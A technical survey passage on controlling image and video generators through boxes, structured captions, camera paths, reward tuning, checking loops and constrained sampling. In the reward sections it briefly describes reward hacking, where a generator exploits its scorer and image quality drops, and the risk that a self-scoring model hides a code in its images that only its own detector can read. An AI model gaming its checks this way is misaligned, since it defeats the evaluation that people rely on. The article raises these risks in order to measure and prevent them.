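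This ranking doesn't hold on every benchmark. *CyCLeGen* (2026) reports the average overlap between requested and detected boxes on OverLayBench, which tests overlapping objects. On the benchmark's simplest scenes, InstanceDiffusion reached 71%, PlanGen 63% and GLIGEN 61%, while CreatiLayout, a newer model with three times GLIGEN's parameters, reached 59%. Crowded scenes are harder. Extra training on overlapping objects raised the best model in *OverLay++* (2026) from 45.8% to only 46.9% on a benchmark of dense layouts, although its colour, texture and shape scores each rose by more than seven points.

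### The cup and the umbrella with boxes

To generate "a cup left of an umbrella", a model that takes boxes as inputs needs one box for each object, and a simple program can choose them. The program in *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (2026) places the first box at random, leaves room for the second, and tries again if the relation can't hold. Suppose the cup's box runs from 10% to 35% of the image's width and the umbrella's from 50% to 95%. From the first denoising step, the patches on the left can use a token that combines "cup" with the coordinates of its box, so the blurred mass that forms there should become the cup.

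The coordinates now specify the arrangement that the words "left of" described. The model only has to learn to draw a named object inside a given box, and every training image with a labelled cup helps it learn this, wherever the cup is. With reward tuning, the generator has to learn what the words mean from its own attempts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which failed this prompt 32 times in a row before tuning, had to learn the arrangement from successes on other prompts.

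Boxes also require more precision than words, because they specify where on the left the cup should go. If the cup appears 5% of the image's width too far to the right, it is still left of the umbrella, and GenEval would accept it. But its intersection over union with the requested box is 0.20/0.30, or 67%, which is a match at a threshold of 50% and a miss at 75%. An AP of 54.6 therefore isn't comparable to the 99% that reward tuning with Flow-GRPO reached on GenEval's position prompts, which test only relative position.

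### Captions with a field for each attribute

A third design keeps text as the input but gives it a fixed form. In *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*, Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary captions omit most of what an image contains, so a generator trained on them learns to guess the missing details and ignore some instructions. They trained FIBO, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Bria, on captions that describe the same attributes for every image. Each caption lists features such as position, size, colour and texture for each object, along with the image's lighting, depth of field and composition. The captions average 1,160 tokens.

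Training on captions this long takes a lot of compute, particularly because FIBO uses the output of many layers of a language model. FIBO reserves half of the numbers representing each text token for the current layer's output, discards that half after each block and refills it from the next layer. This avoids appending each layer's output as extra tokens, which would lengthen the sequence further. In a smaller test model, the method cut the time per training step from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds.

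Gutflaish and colleagues tested how much the captions can convey by captioning 60 real images, regenerating each from its caption alone, and asking people which of two models' versions was closer to the original. FIBO beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 91% of comparisons. Against Qwen-Image, which is more than twice its size, FIBO won 59% and lost 22%. On GenEval's position prompts, FIBO scored 80%, Qwen-Image 77%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 23%.

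Part of the benefit may come from the fixed order. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, by Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), compares fine-tuning two older generators on captions that always run from subject to setting, aesthetics and camera with fine-tuning them on randomly shuffled captions. Training on the ordered captions consistently led to images that matched their prompts better.

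In the strongest successor, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) put boxes, depth and relations between objects into text fields as well. They tuned Qwen-Image on these captions, then repeated the training with the same images and budget but free-form captions. In both versions, a trained language model wrote the full caption from the user's request. The structured version scored 72.5 on GenEval 2 and the free-form version 56.2.

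They also trained a smaller generator, BAGEL, separately at each of six levels of detail.

| Fields in the caption | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Basic description | 46.8 |
| With boxes | 48.7 |
| With scene context | 49.7 |
| With changing attributes, such as actions | 52.9 |
| With depth and relations | 55.2 |
| With photography of each object | 57.7 |

Adding boxes to the captions raised the GenEval 2 score by less than two points, though the gain from each field depends on the order in which the researchers added the fields. GenEval 2 checks whether an image satisfies the request, so these scores don't show how closely an object fits the box in its caption.

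### Cameras, moving objects and actions

A camera path lists the camera's position and rotation in each frame, and the developer feeds it into a video generator alongside the prompt. To check the result, a program estimates the camera's path from the finished video. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) distinguishes absolute error, which compares the camera's position and rotation in each frame with those requested, from relative error, which compares its movement between consecutive frames with the requested movement. If the camera jumps 5° off course once and then moves perfectly, every later frame has an absolute error of 5°, but only one step has a relative error. If it trembles by 1° to alternate sides of its path, the absolute error is only 1°, but each step has a relative error of 2°, and viewers would see the picture shake.

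An object trajectory input gives each object's position over time, for instance as a box in every frame. Kuang and colleagues tuned driving models that take such boxes in three dimensions. Even after tuning, the objects that a detector found in videos from one of these models, MagicDrive-V2, were on average 84 centimetres from their boxes. An error that size could put a parked car partly in the traffic lane.

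Action inputs, such as a steering command or a key press, specify the next change instead of the final position. The model generates the next frames from the previous ones and the action, so small errors can add up. If every turn comes out 5% too large, a requested quarter turn ends 4.5° too far, and all later movement starts from the wrong heading.

Error figures for video can be too low because they often leave out complete failures. The driving figure excludes objects that the detector couldn't find. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) tests pose control on 600 clips. It counts a joint only if the pose estimator is confident about it in both the requested and the generated skeleton, and it skips frames with fewer than three such joints, so a frame from which the person has vanished is left out of the average.

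### What controls cost

All these designs need a control for every training image, and people can't label millions of images by hand. Lin and colleagues ran three programs over two million images to extract depth, regions and edges. Zou and colleagues used about six million images with automatically detected boxes and discarded images with more than ten boxes, so their model was trained on few images of crowds. A commercial vision-language model wrote about 139 billion tokens for FIBO's 120 million images.

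Wrong labels do more damage than missing ones, because they teach the network that the control and the image need not agree. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) measures this risk as the share of a caption's claims that the image doesn't support. At a risk of 4%, a caption with 50 claims contains two false ones. Chen and colleagues found that, across 15 caption formats, a score that penalised false attributes more than omissions explained 94% of the variation in training loss, compared with 54% for a balanced score, though they had chosen the first score's weighting using the same training runs. Because vision-language models often confused the left and right sides of people's bodies, Chen and colleagues added specialised programs for pose and depth.

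Users have to supply the control. Drawing two boxes is easy, but few people can draw a depth map or want to write a thousand words in a fixed format. Users can instead extract a control from an existing picture or have a language model write one. If they use a language model, the result also depends on what it writes.

Controls can also conflict with the text or with each other. *ReGround* (2024) found that GLIGEN's box layer made the generator omit parts of the prompt because the image features pass through that layer before they reach the text. When Lin and colleagues gave PixelControl both a depth map and an edge drawing, its depth error rose from 0.14 to 0.18, even though both controls described the same image. Combining a pose from one photograph with a background from another would probably reduce accuracy more.

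A control may also be ambiguous. A stick figure of a person facing the camera can look much like one of a person facing away, and *LISA* (2026) shows a case in which ControlNet generated a person facing the wrong way.

Mood has no natural control input. Chen and colleagues' format includes a field for atmosphere, but their likelihood-based measure of how much a caption reveals about its image excludes atmosphere, global lighting and style. Gutflaish and colleagues found that vision-language models were reliable on objective content but tended to flatter on subjective matters, and added scores from two aesthetic predictors. A program can measure the error in a depth map, but when two people disagree about whether a street looks melancholy, no label is correct for both, and a preference for one picture over another may be the best evidence available.

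### Rewards for obeying the control

Reinforcement learning can make a model follow its controls more closely, and a control makes the reward easier to define. The requested value is known for every image, and the size of the error can usually be measured. Even when every image in a group misses the requested bounding box, some may miss by less than others, and that difference can provide a training signal.

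In the last stage of *EchoGen*, the model generates an image from a set of boxes, then locates the described objects in that image. The reward increases as the boxes it finds get closer to the ones it was given. This stage raised AP from 52.4 to 54.6. It needs no real images, and AP still reached 54.0 with random boxes. But the preceding stage, which combined supervised training with the same loop, had raised AP by more than twice as much. When Zou and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model with an AP below 40, accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that such a model produces too few accurate images for the reward to be informative, which resembles the problem with prompts where every attempt fails.

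A model that scores its own images could also learn to hide a code in them that only its own box detector can read. Zou and colleagues note this risk and kept supervised image training in the preceding stage to prevent it. A separate detector measured AP, so the reported gain does not depend on the model's own scores. The loop itself seems to matter, because a version of *CyCLeGen* trained with reinforcement learning but without the loop had an average overlap of 57%, below PlanGen's 63%.

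Other systems use an external check of whether the output follows the control. *Layout-Conditioned Autoregressive Text-to-Image Generation via Structured Masking* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compare the contents of each box with its description, adds a human-preference score for quality, and gives the layout reward more weight inside the boxes. The camera-control method described above scores a video in short segments, so the reward shows where the camera departed from the specified path.

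Reward hacking still occurs in generators that take controls as inputs. *SceneDesigner* (2025) trains a generator to follow nine numbers for each object, three each for position, size and orientation. Without the loss term meant to preserve the model's prior abilities, the generator exploited the reward and image quality fell. Even with an exact target for orientation, a generator can still draw an ugly chair that scores well on the program that measures orientation.

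### Which requirements each design meets

The evidence on reachability, consistency across prompts, calibration and independence is uneven.

| Design | Reachable values | Consistency across prompts | Calibration | Independence of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side network | Any layout the map can show, though small regions may vanish | Good on average over varied images | Best measured, with a depth error of 14% | Weak, since a depth map fixes shape as well as position |
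| Labelled boxes | Wide range of positions, worse in crowds | Falls as scenes become denser | Moderate | Colour and shape stay free, but parts of the prompt may drop out |
| Structured captions | Widest range of attributes | Promising on unusual scenes | Largely unmeasured | Good in examples |
| Camera and object paths | Depends on the movements in the training videos | Little evidence | Measurable, but failures often go uncounted | Little evidence |

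The entry on independence for structured captions is based on example images. Gutflaish and colleagues changed one caption field, such as the colour of a mug, kept the random seed fixed, and usually saw only that feature change. Chen and colleagues show similar edits that preserve much of the composition. Neither group reports how much the other attributes changed.

Reachability is the hardest to prove. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee scales poorly when an attribute has many possible values, as even a single box does. If each corner can fall on ten positions across and ten down, there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 possible boxes. By their formula, it would take about 21,500 images with randomly requested boxes to have a 95% chance of seeing every possible box, even for one object, one starting prompt and a model that never made a mistake.

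Consistency would be easier to test. A researcher could fix one pair of boxes, vary the rest of the prompt from an empty table to a crowded market, and count how often both objects stay in their boxes. The tests above change the prompt and the control together and report averages, which can hide the fact that a control always fails in one setting, such as kitchens.

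## Planning, checking and constraining the output

Control inputs such as boxes help only if someone supplies them, and most users type a sentence instead. Software around the generator can make up for the missing inputs without changing the generator's weights, though it adds computation to every request. A language model can plan the image before generation starts, a checker can find faults in the result and have them repaired, and a modified sampler can steer the image towards a condition as it forms.

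### Planning before drawing

LayoutGPT and LLM-grounded Diffusion, two systems from 2023, use a language model as a layout planner. For "a cup left of an umbrella", a planner of this kind works as follows:

1. The language model lists the objects in the request.
2. It writes the coordinates of a box for each one.
3. An ordinary program can confirm that the cup's box ends before the umbrella's begins.
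4. A generator that accepts boxes draws the picture.

A planner can also work out a layout that the user only implied. For example, "a table set for six" should have six plates, and a language model can infer that more easily than an image generator can.

A plan written as an ordinary prompt may not be enough. On GenOlympiad, using a language model to rewrite the prompts did not help with three-dimensional space. Bounding boxes remove some of the ambiguity of a text plan, but the planner still does not receive the generated image, so nothing corrects the mistake if it makes the cup larger than the umbrella or if the generator does not follow a box.

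### Checking one requirement at a time

EPIC, a system that Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) present in *EPIC*, inspects each image and decides how to repair it. For the prompt "three red cups to the left of four blue bowls", it takes these steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements covering the number of cups and bowls, their colours and their positions. It also writes several rewordings of the prompt.
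2. The generator draws an image from one of the rewordings.
3. Separate tools mark each requirement as satisfied, uncertain or violated. An object detector counts the cups and bowls, their outlines give the positions, and a model that compares image regions with phrases judges the colours.
4. If every requirement is satisfied, EPIC returns the image.
5. Otherwise it picks a failed requirement. A wrong colour usually leads to an edit, while a wrong position leads to a new image, because the whole layout has to change. If edits keep failing, EPIC also starts again.
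6. After 32 runs of the generator or editor, it returns the best image so far.

EPIC keeps its checklist fixed, while an earlier system called RAISE revises its checklist after each round, so one misjudged image can change what RAISE checks for later.

Mun and colleagues compared several methods on GenEval 2, all with FLUX.2 [klein] 9B as the generator. Scores are percentages, and costs are averages per prompt.

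| Method | GenEval 2 | Generator or editor runs | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 34.2 | 1 | – |
| Best of 32 | 41.6 | 32 | – |
| T2I-Copilot | 36.6 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

Best-of-32 used more than twice as many runs as EPIC but achieved a fifth of the gain. EPIC can repair the fault in a nearly correct image, whereas best-of-32 can only choose among finished images.

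The choice between editing and redrawing mattered less than one might expect, since a version that chose its actions at random still scored 65.9. Removing the rewordings lowered the score the most, to 59.7. Replacing the separate checking tools with a single multimodal language model lowered the score to 63.7 and the average number of runs to 5.8, probably because that model accepted faulty images too early.

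EPIC's own tools more often reject a requirement that an image meets than accept one that it doesn't. In an audit of 1,000 decisions, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, 91.7% of the requirements that the tools marked as satisfied were satisfied, but the tools recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that the images met. If such errors were independent, an image that met all five of its requirements would pass all five checks only 0.618⁵ ≈ 9% of the time. Real errors overlap, and a language model can overrule some of them, but many runs probably still try to repair images that were already correct.

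The gains are also much smaller on less formulaic prompts. The list of requirements was complete for 98% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 74% of those in DrawBench, an older and more varied collection. On 600 natural-language prompts from UniGenBench++, EPIC scored 83.3, compared with 81.1 for a single image and 85.8 for T2I-Copilot, and neither difference from EPIC was statistically significant. In a blind study on DrawBench, people showed no significant preference, on either quality or prompt match, between EPIC's images and those of any other method, including single images. EPIC's large advantage therefore depends on using an automatic judge and prompts that resemble lists of checkable items.

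### Revising the workflow

A checker can also trigger changes to the process that makes the image. The program ComfyUI lets users build that process as a graph, with one node to encode the prompt, another to run the sampler, and so on. In ComfyClaw (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model builds and revises the graph.

It starts with the smallest graph that can produce an image, then adds nodes, for example to give each region its own prompt. A vision-language model splits the request into requirements, marks each as passed or failed, and suggests changes to the graph. It also rates overall quality from 0 to 10. The two judgements form one score,

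score = 0.6·(share of requirements passed) + 0.4·(quality/10)

and revision continues until the score is high enough or the allowed rounds run out. ComfyClaw then returns the best image from any round, since some revisions make things worse. For a clock to the left of three glass pigs, it adjusted the boundary between regions over several rounds, and the score rose from 0.31 to 0.96.

A combined score can hide a failed requirement. In ComfyClaw, an image that meets nine of ten requirements and gets full marks for quality scores 0.94, which counts as a success because the threshold is 0.9. But EPIC would normally keep working on that image.

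ComfyClaw also learns from earlier requests by writing instructions, called skills, for problems that recur. It tests each new skill on three fresh prompts and keeps it if the average score doesn't fall. This is a weak test, because a useless skill will often pass by chance.

The table gives GenEval 2 scores for two image models. The baseline uses the same language model and tools but runs the workflow once, without feedback.

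| Language model | LongCat-Image, once | LongCat-Image, ComfyClaw | Z-Image-Turbo, once | Z-Image-Turbo, ComfyClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | 54.8 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 30.4 | 47.1 | 36.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.4 | 21.9 | 32.8 | 36.2 |

The weakest language model gained only three to six points, so a loop's benefit depends heavily on the language model that runs it. Averaged over all the benchmarks, ComfyClaw scored about 10 points more than a version without refinement and 4 more than one without new skills. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from feedback on the current image. With Claude as the language model, two annotators' average rating on GenEval 2 prompts also rose from 3.6 out of 5 to 4.0 for LongCat-Image and 4.4 for Z-Image-Turbo.

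### Training the corrections into the generator

A correction loop makes the same kinds of correction for every user. Hindsight Twins, a method from November 2026, trains the generator to make them itself. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with simpler versions of this idea. In its example, a generator is asked for "four brown monkeys" and draws three. A vision-language model acting as a critic detects the error and writes a fuller prompt, which asks for four monkeys but also puts them on a mossy log at sunset. A generator trained to imitate its own behaviour under the fuller prompt learns to add the sunset as well as to draw the right number of monkeys.

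In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at the high noise levels where layout forms, only 5.7% of the energy of such an update pointed in the direction of the correction. Hindsight Twins isolates that direction by using the critic's description twice, once with "four" and once with "three". It adds noise to the faulty image and trains the generator, given the user's original prompt, towards the velocity

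target = v(original prompt) + 2λt·[v(description with "four") − v(description with "three")]

where λ sets the strength of the correction and t is the noise level. The log and the sunset appear in both descriptions, so their effects largely cancel. The method also copies the text encoder's output for the unchanged words from one description to the other, because changing one word would otherwise alter how the encoder represents its neighbours.

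After four rounds of training on 800 separate prompts, Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 31.8 to 49.0 on GenEval 2. Its scores from a judge in a different model family also rose substantially, from 48.8 to 62.8. DiffusionNFT, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, reached only 27.4 when it also had one image per prompt, but it learns by comparing images within a group, so it can't learn much from a single image. With four images per prompt, it was still 11 points behind. In separate tests on held-out GenEval 2 prompts, Hindsight Twins raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 19.6 to 30.7, but raised a four-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein] only from 23.5 to 25.4.

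Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the critic's bias carried over to the generator by instructing the critic to add sunset light to every description. Two simpler training methods then produced sunsets in 82% to nearly 100% of test images. With Hindsight Twins, the share stayed at 1% to 2%, about the same as before training. Random errors in the critiques did less harm than this systematic bias. When half of the critiques came from unrelated images, the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 30.9 to 28.4, still far above the untuned model's score.

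### Pushing the sampler towards a constraint

Some requirements are simple enough for the sampler to enforce while it draws. The ideal result is the generator's usual distribution with every forbidden image removed. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) writes it as

p_C(x) ∝ p(x)·1_C(x)

where C is the set of allowed images and 1_C(x) is 1 for images in the set and 0 for all others. The formula for ideal preference tuning gives the same distribution if the reward is 1 for allowed images and 0 for others and the KL penalty shrinks to nothing. As in that formula, an image that the generator never produces stays impossible.

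Projection replaces an image with the nearest allowed one. If exactly 30% of the pixels must be dark, a program can sort the pixels by brightness and change only those nearest the threshold until the count is right. In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), Zampini, Christopher and colleagues used projection on images of porous materials, in which dark pixels represent holes. Their generator works on compressed images, so at each step they decode the image, measure how far it is from an allowed one, and send the gradient back through the decoder to adjust the compressed version. A final projection on the decoded pixels makes the porosity exact. When a text prompt specified the porosity instead, only 32% of images came within 10% of the target.

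Zampini and colleagues state their guarantee for convex sets, which contain every weighted average of any two members. The porosity constraint is not convex, although they describe it that way. For example, if exactly one of two pixels must have a brightness below zero, the images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both qualify, but their average, (0, 0), has no pixel below zero. The guarantee still holds because sorting finds the right pixels to change. In practice, the guarantee depends on whether a program can compute the projection.

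Enforcing a constraint exactly can make the output unrealistic. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (2025) reports that, on a difficult design task, projection at every step never converged when it had to meet all the requirements. When it had to meet only the global requirements, every protein met them, but none had a realistic structure.

*MintFlow* (Park, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller intervention. It runs the sampler once, measures how far the finished image misses the constraint, and works backwards to find the smallest change to an intermediate image that would correct it. If the finished image is 0.2 too bright, and a change of size 1 in the most effective direction alters its brightness by 0.5, the required change has size 0.4. This calculation treats the sampler as locally linear. Park and colleagues prove that the remaining error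 is at most a constant times the square of the change, so small corrections are much more accurate than large ones. On 64-by-64 images with missing parts, MintFlow's constraint error was about one-thirtieth that of the best alternative, and each image took 0.2 seconds. These images are far smaller than those users request from current generators.

### A theorem for constrained sampling

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, prove a guarantee that doesn't require a convex set. Let h(x) be a measure that is zero or more when image x is allowed and negative when it isn't. The initial noise usually violates the constraint, so the method adds an allowance ε and tracks

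H = h(x) + ε

The theorem has three assumptions:

- ε starts large enough that H is not negative for the initial noise.
- ε falls to zero by the last step.
- At every step, the sampler applies a correction that makes the next value of H at least (1 − αΔt) times the current one. Here Δt is the step size, α is a positive constant, and αΔt is at most 1.

The finished image satisfies the constraint because H never becomes negative and ε is zero at the end, which leaves h(x) ≥ 0. H stays at zero or above because it starts there and each step multiplies its lower limit by a nonnegative number. If the noise misses the constraint by 3 units and ε falls steadily, the image may miss by at most 1.5 units halfway through and by nothing at the end.

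The proof is sound, but it depends mainly on the third assumption. The algorithm enforces only a linear approximation of that condition to keep the calculation fast, and Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the error that can build up. They observed no violations in their experiments.

In one experiment, a generator of bedroom pictures had to include a particular 50-by-70-pixel window at a fixed position, with a separate colour constraint on each of the window's pixels. The window appeared as required in a plausible room, and the rest of the picture kept about 90% of its usual variety. The corrections that enforced the constraints added roughly 13% to the running time. When the researchers switched the corrections off for the last 30% of the process, the window kept its overall appearance but lost the thin bars across the glass.

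### What the guarantee covers

Any property that a program can calculate from the pixels is a good candidate for a guarantee. For example, a program can measure the average saturation of a finished image and adjust it to the requested level. A fixed region is simpler still, because the program can copy the required pixels into place. Constraining the sampler as well can help the generator make the rest of the picture fit.

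The guarantee is weaker when the generator works on compressed images. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the window came out blurred and discoloured. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which can't be inverted exactly. There may be no compressed image that decodes to the required pixels, in which case no correction can satisfy the theorem's assumption. The linear approximation is probably also less accurate through a decoder. A final correction to the decoded pixels restores exactness but may leave a visible seam.

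A program needs a trained recogniser to check a constraint such as "the image contains a cup", because no formula defines a cup. Any mathematical guarantee then covers only the recogniser's output, not whether the image actually contains a cup. Zampini and colleagues tried to stop a generator from drawing Mickey Mouse by using a classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. The share of images that showed the character fell from 33% to 10%, which is a useful reduction but not a guarantee. When Gadginmath and colleagues used classifiers as constraints, the classifiers rated some unsafe images as safe with such high confidence that the sampler made no correction. Steering an image towards a higher recogniser score can also exploit the recogniser's errors, as reward hacking does.

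A request for a cup to the left of an umbrella combines two kinds of constraint. A program can guarantee that one box lies to the left of another, but checking that the boxes contain a cup and an umbrella depends on a recogniser.

### Motion from a simulator

A physics simulator can calculate the movement in a video before the generator generates the appearance. In *PhysLoop* (2026), a language-model agent sets up the objects and initial conditions, and Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, calculates the motion. The simulation records depth, object outlines and events such as contacts. Once the simulation passes a set of checks, a video model turns the plain rendering into the requested style, using the simulation to guide the movement.

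Simulating the motion first helps with faults that a person can't locate in any single frame. If a video should show rain starting before an umbrella opens, a program can compare the times of the two events. The simulator applies the same rules to every object throughout the clip, but it includes only what the agent has specified. A steel ball will roll past a magnet if the agent left out magnetism. The video model may also depart from the simulated motion when it changes the appearance.

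*MotionCore* (2026) replaces the hand-written simulator with a network that learns how rigid objects move. Its predictions become control inputs for a video generator, which supplies the appearance. The paper reports better physical consistency than larger video generators and similar visual quality, though only for rigid objects. *3DPhysVideo* (2026) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene for the simulation, while *CausalMotion* (2026) plans keyframes and paths without a simulator.

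Simulation requires much more preparation than writing a prompt. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) points out that methods built on reconstructed scenes need an accurate reconstruction and have to start again for each scene. Methods that only take object paths from a simulator still need a lot of engineering, and the simulator limits the kinds of movement they can show, so they suit a bouncing ball far better than a crowd opening umbrellas in the wind.

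### Paying per image or paying once

Mun and colleagues also tested EPIC on Qwen-Image. Their untuned model scored almost the same as the one in the Hindsight Twins study, which allows a rough comparison on GenEval 2, although the Hindsight Twins score covers all 800 prompts and the others cover 240.

| Method | GenEval 2 | Generator or editor runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, one image | 31.3 | 1 |
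| Untuned, best of 32 | 38.3 | 32 |
| T2I-Copilot | 45.8 | 1.1 |
| Hindsight Twins | 49.0 | 1 |
| RAISE | 54.1 | 20.1 |
| EPIC | 69.4 | 13.4 |

Training gave a better single image than choosing the best of 32, and it added no computation to each request. EPIC scored 20 points higher than training but needed more than 13 runs per prompt as well as its checks. At the speed Bhatnagar measured for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the extra runs alone would use about 22 seconds of GPU time per request. That is a little less than choosing among 16 images would use, so a trained model would have to serve somewhat more requests before it saved as much GPU time as its training took. A large service might use EPIC only for difficult prompts, while someone who needs a few exact illustrations could use it every time.

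Errors are also easier to trace in a checking loop. If EPIC returns a picture with a missing bowl, a developer can see whether the bowl was left off the list of requirements, the detector miscounted, or the generator failed to draw it. The developer can then replace the faulty component without retraining the others. A tendency learned in preference tuning, such as adding a sunset, has no single location in the weights, and further training to remove it may change something else.

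Training and checking can also support each other. If a generator satisfies a prompt in 10% of independent attempts, regenerating until an output passes the check takes ten attempts on average. Tuning that raises the rate to 30% cuts the average to about three, and the checker can still catch the remaining failures.
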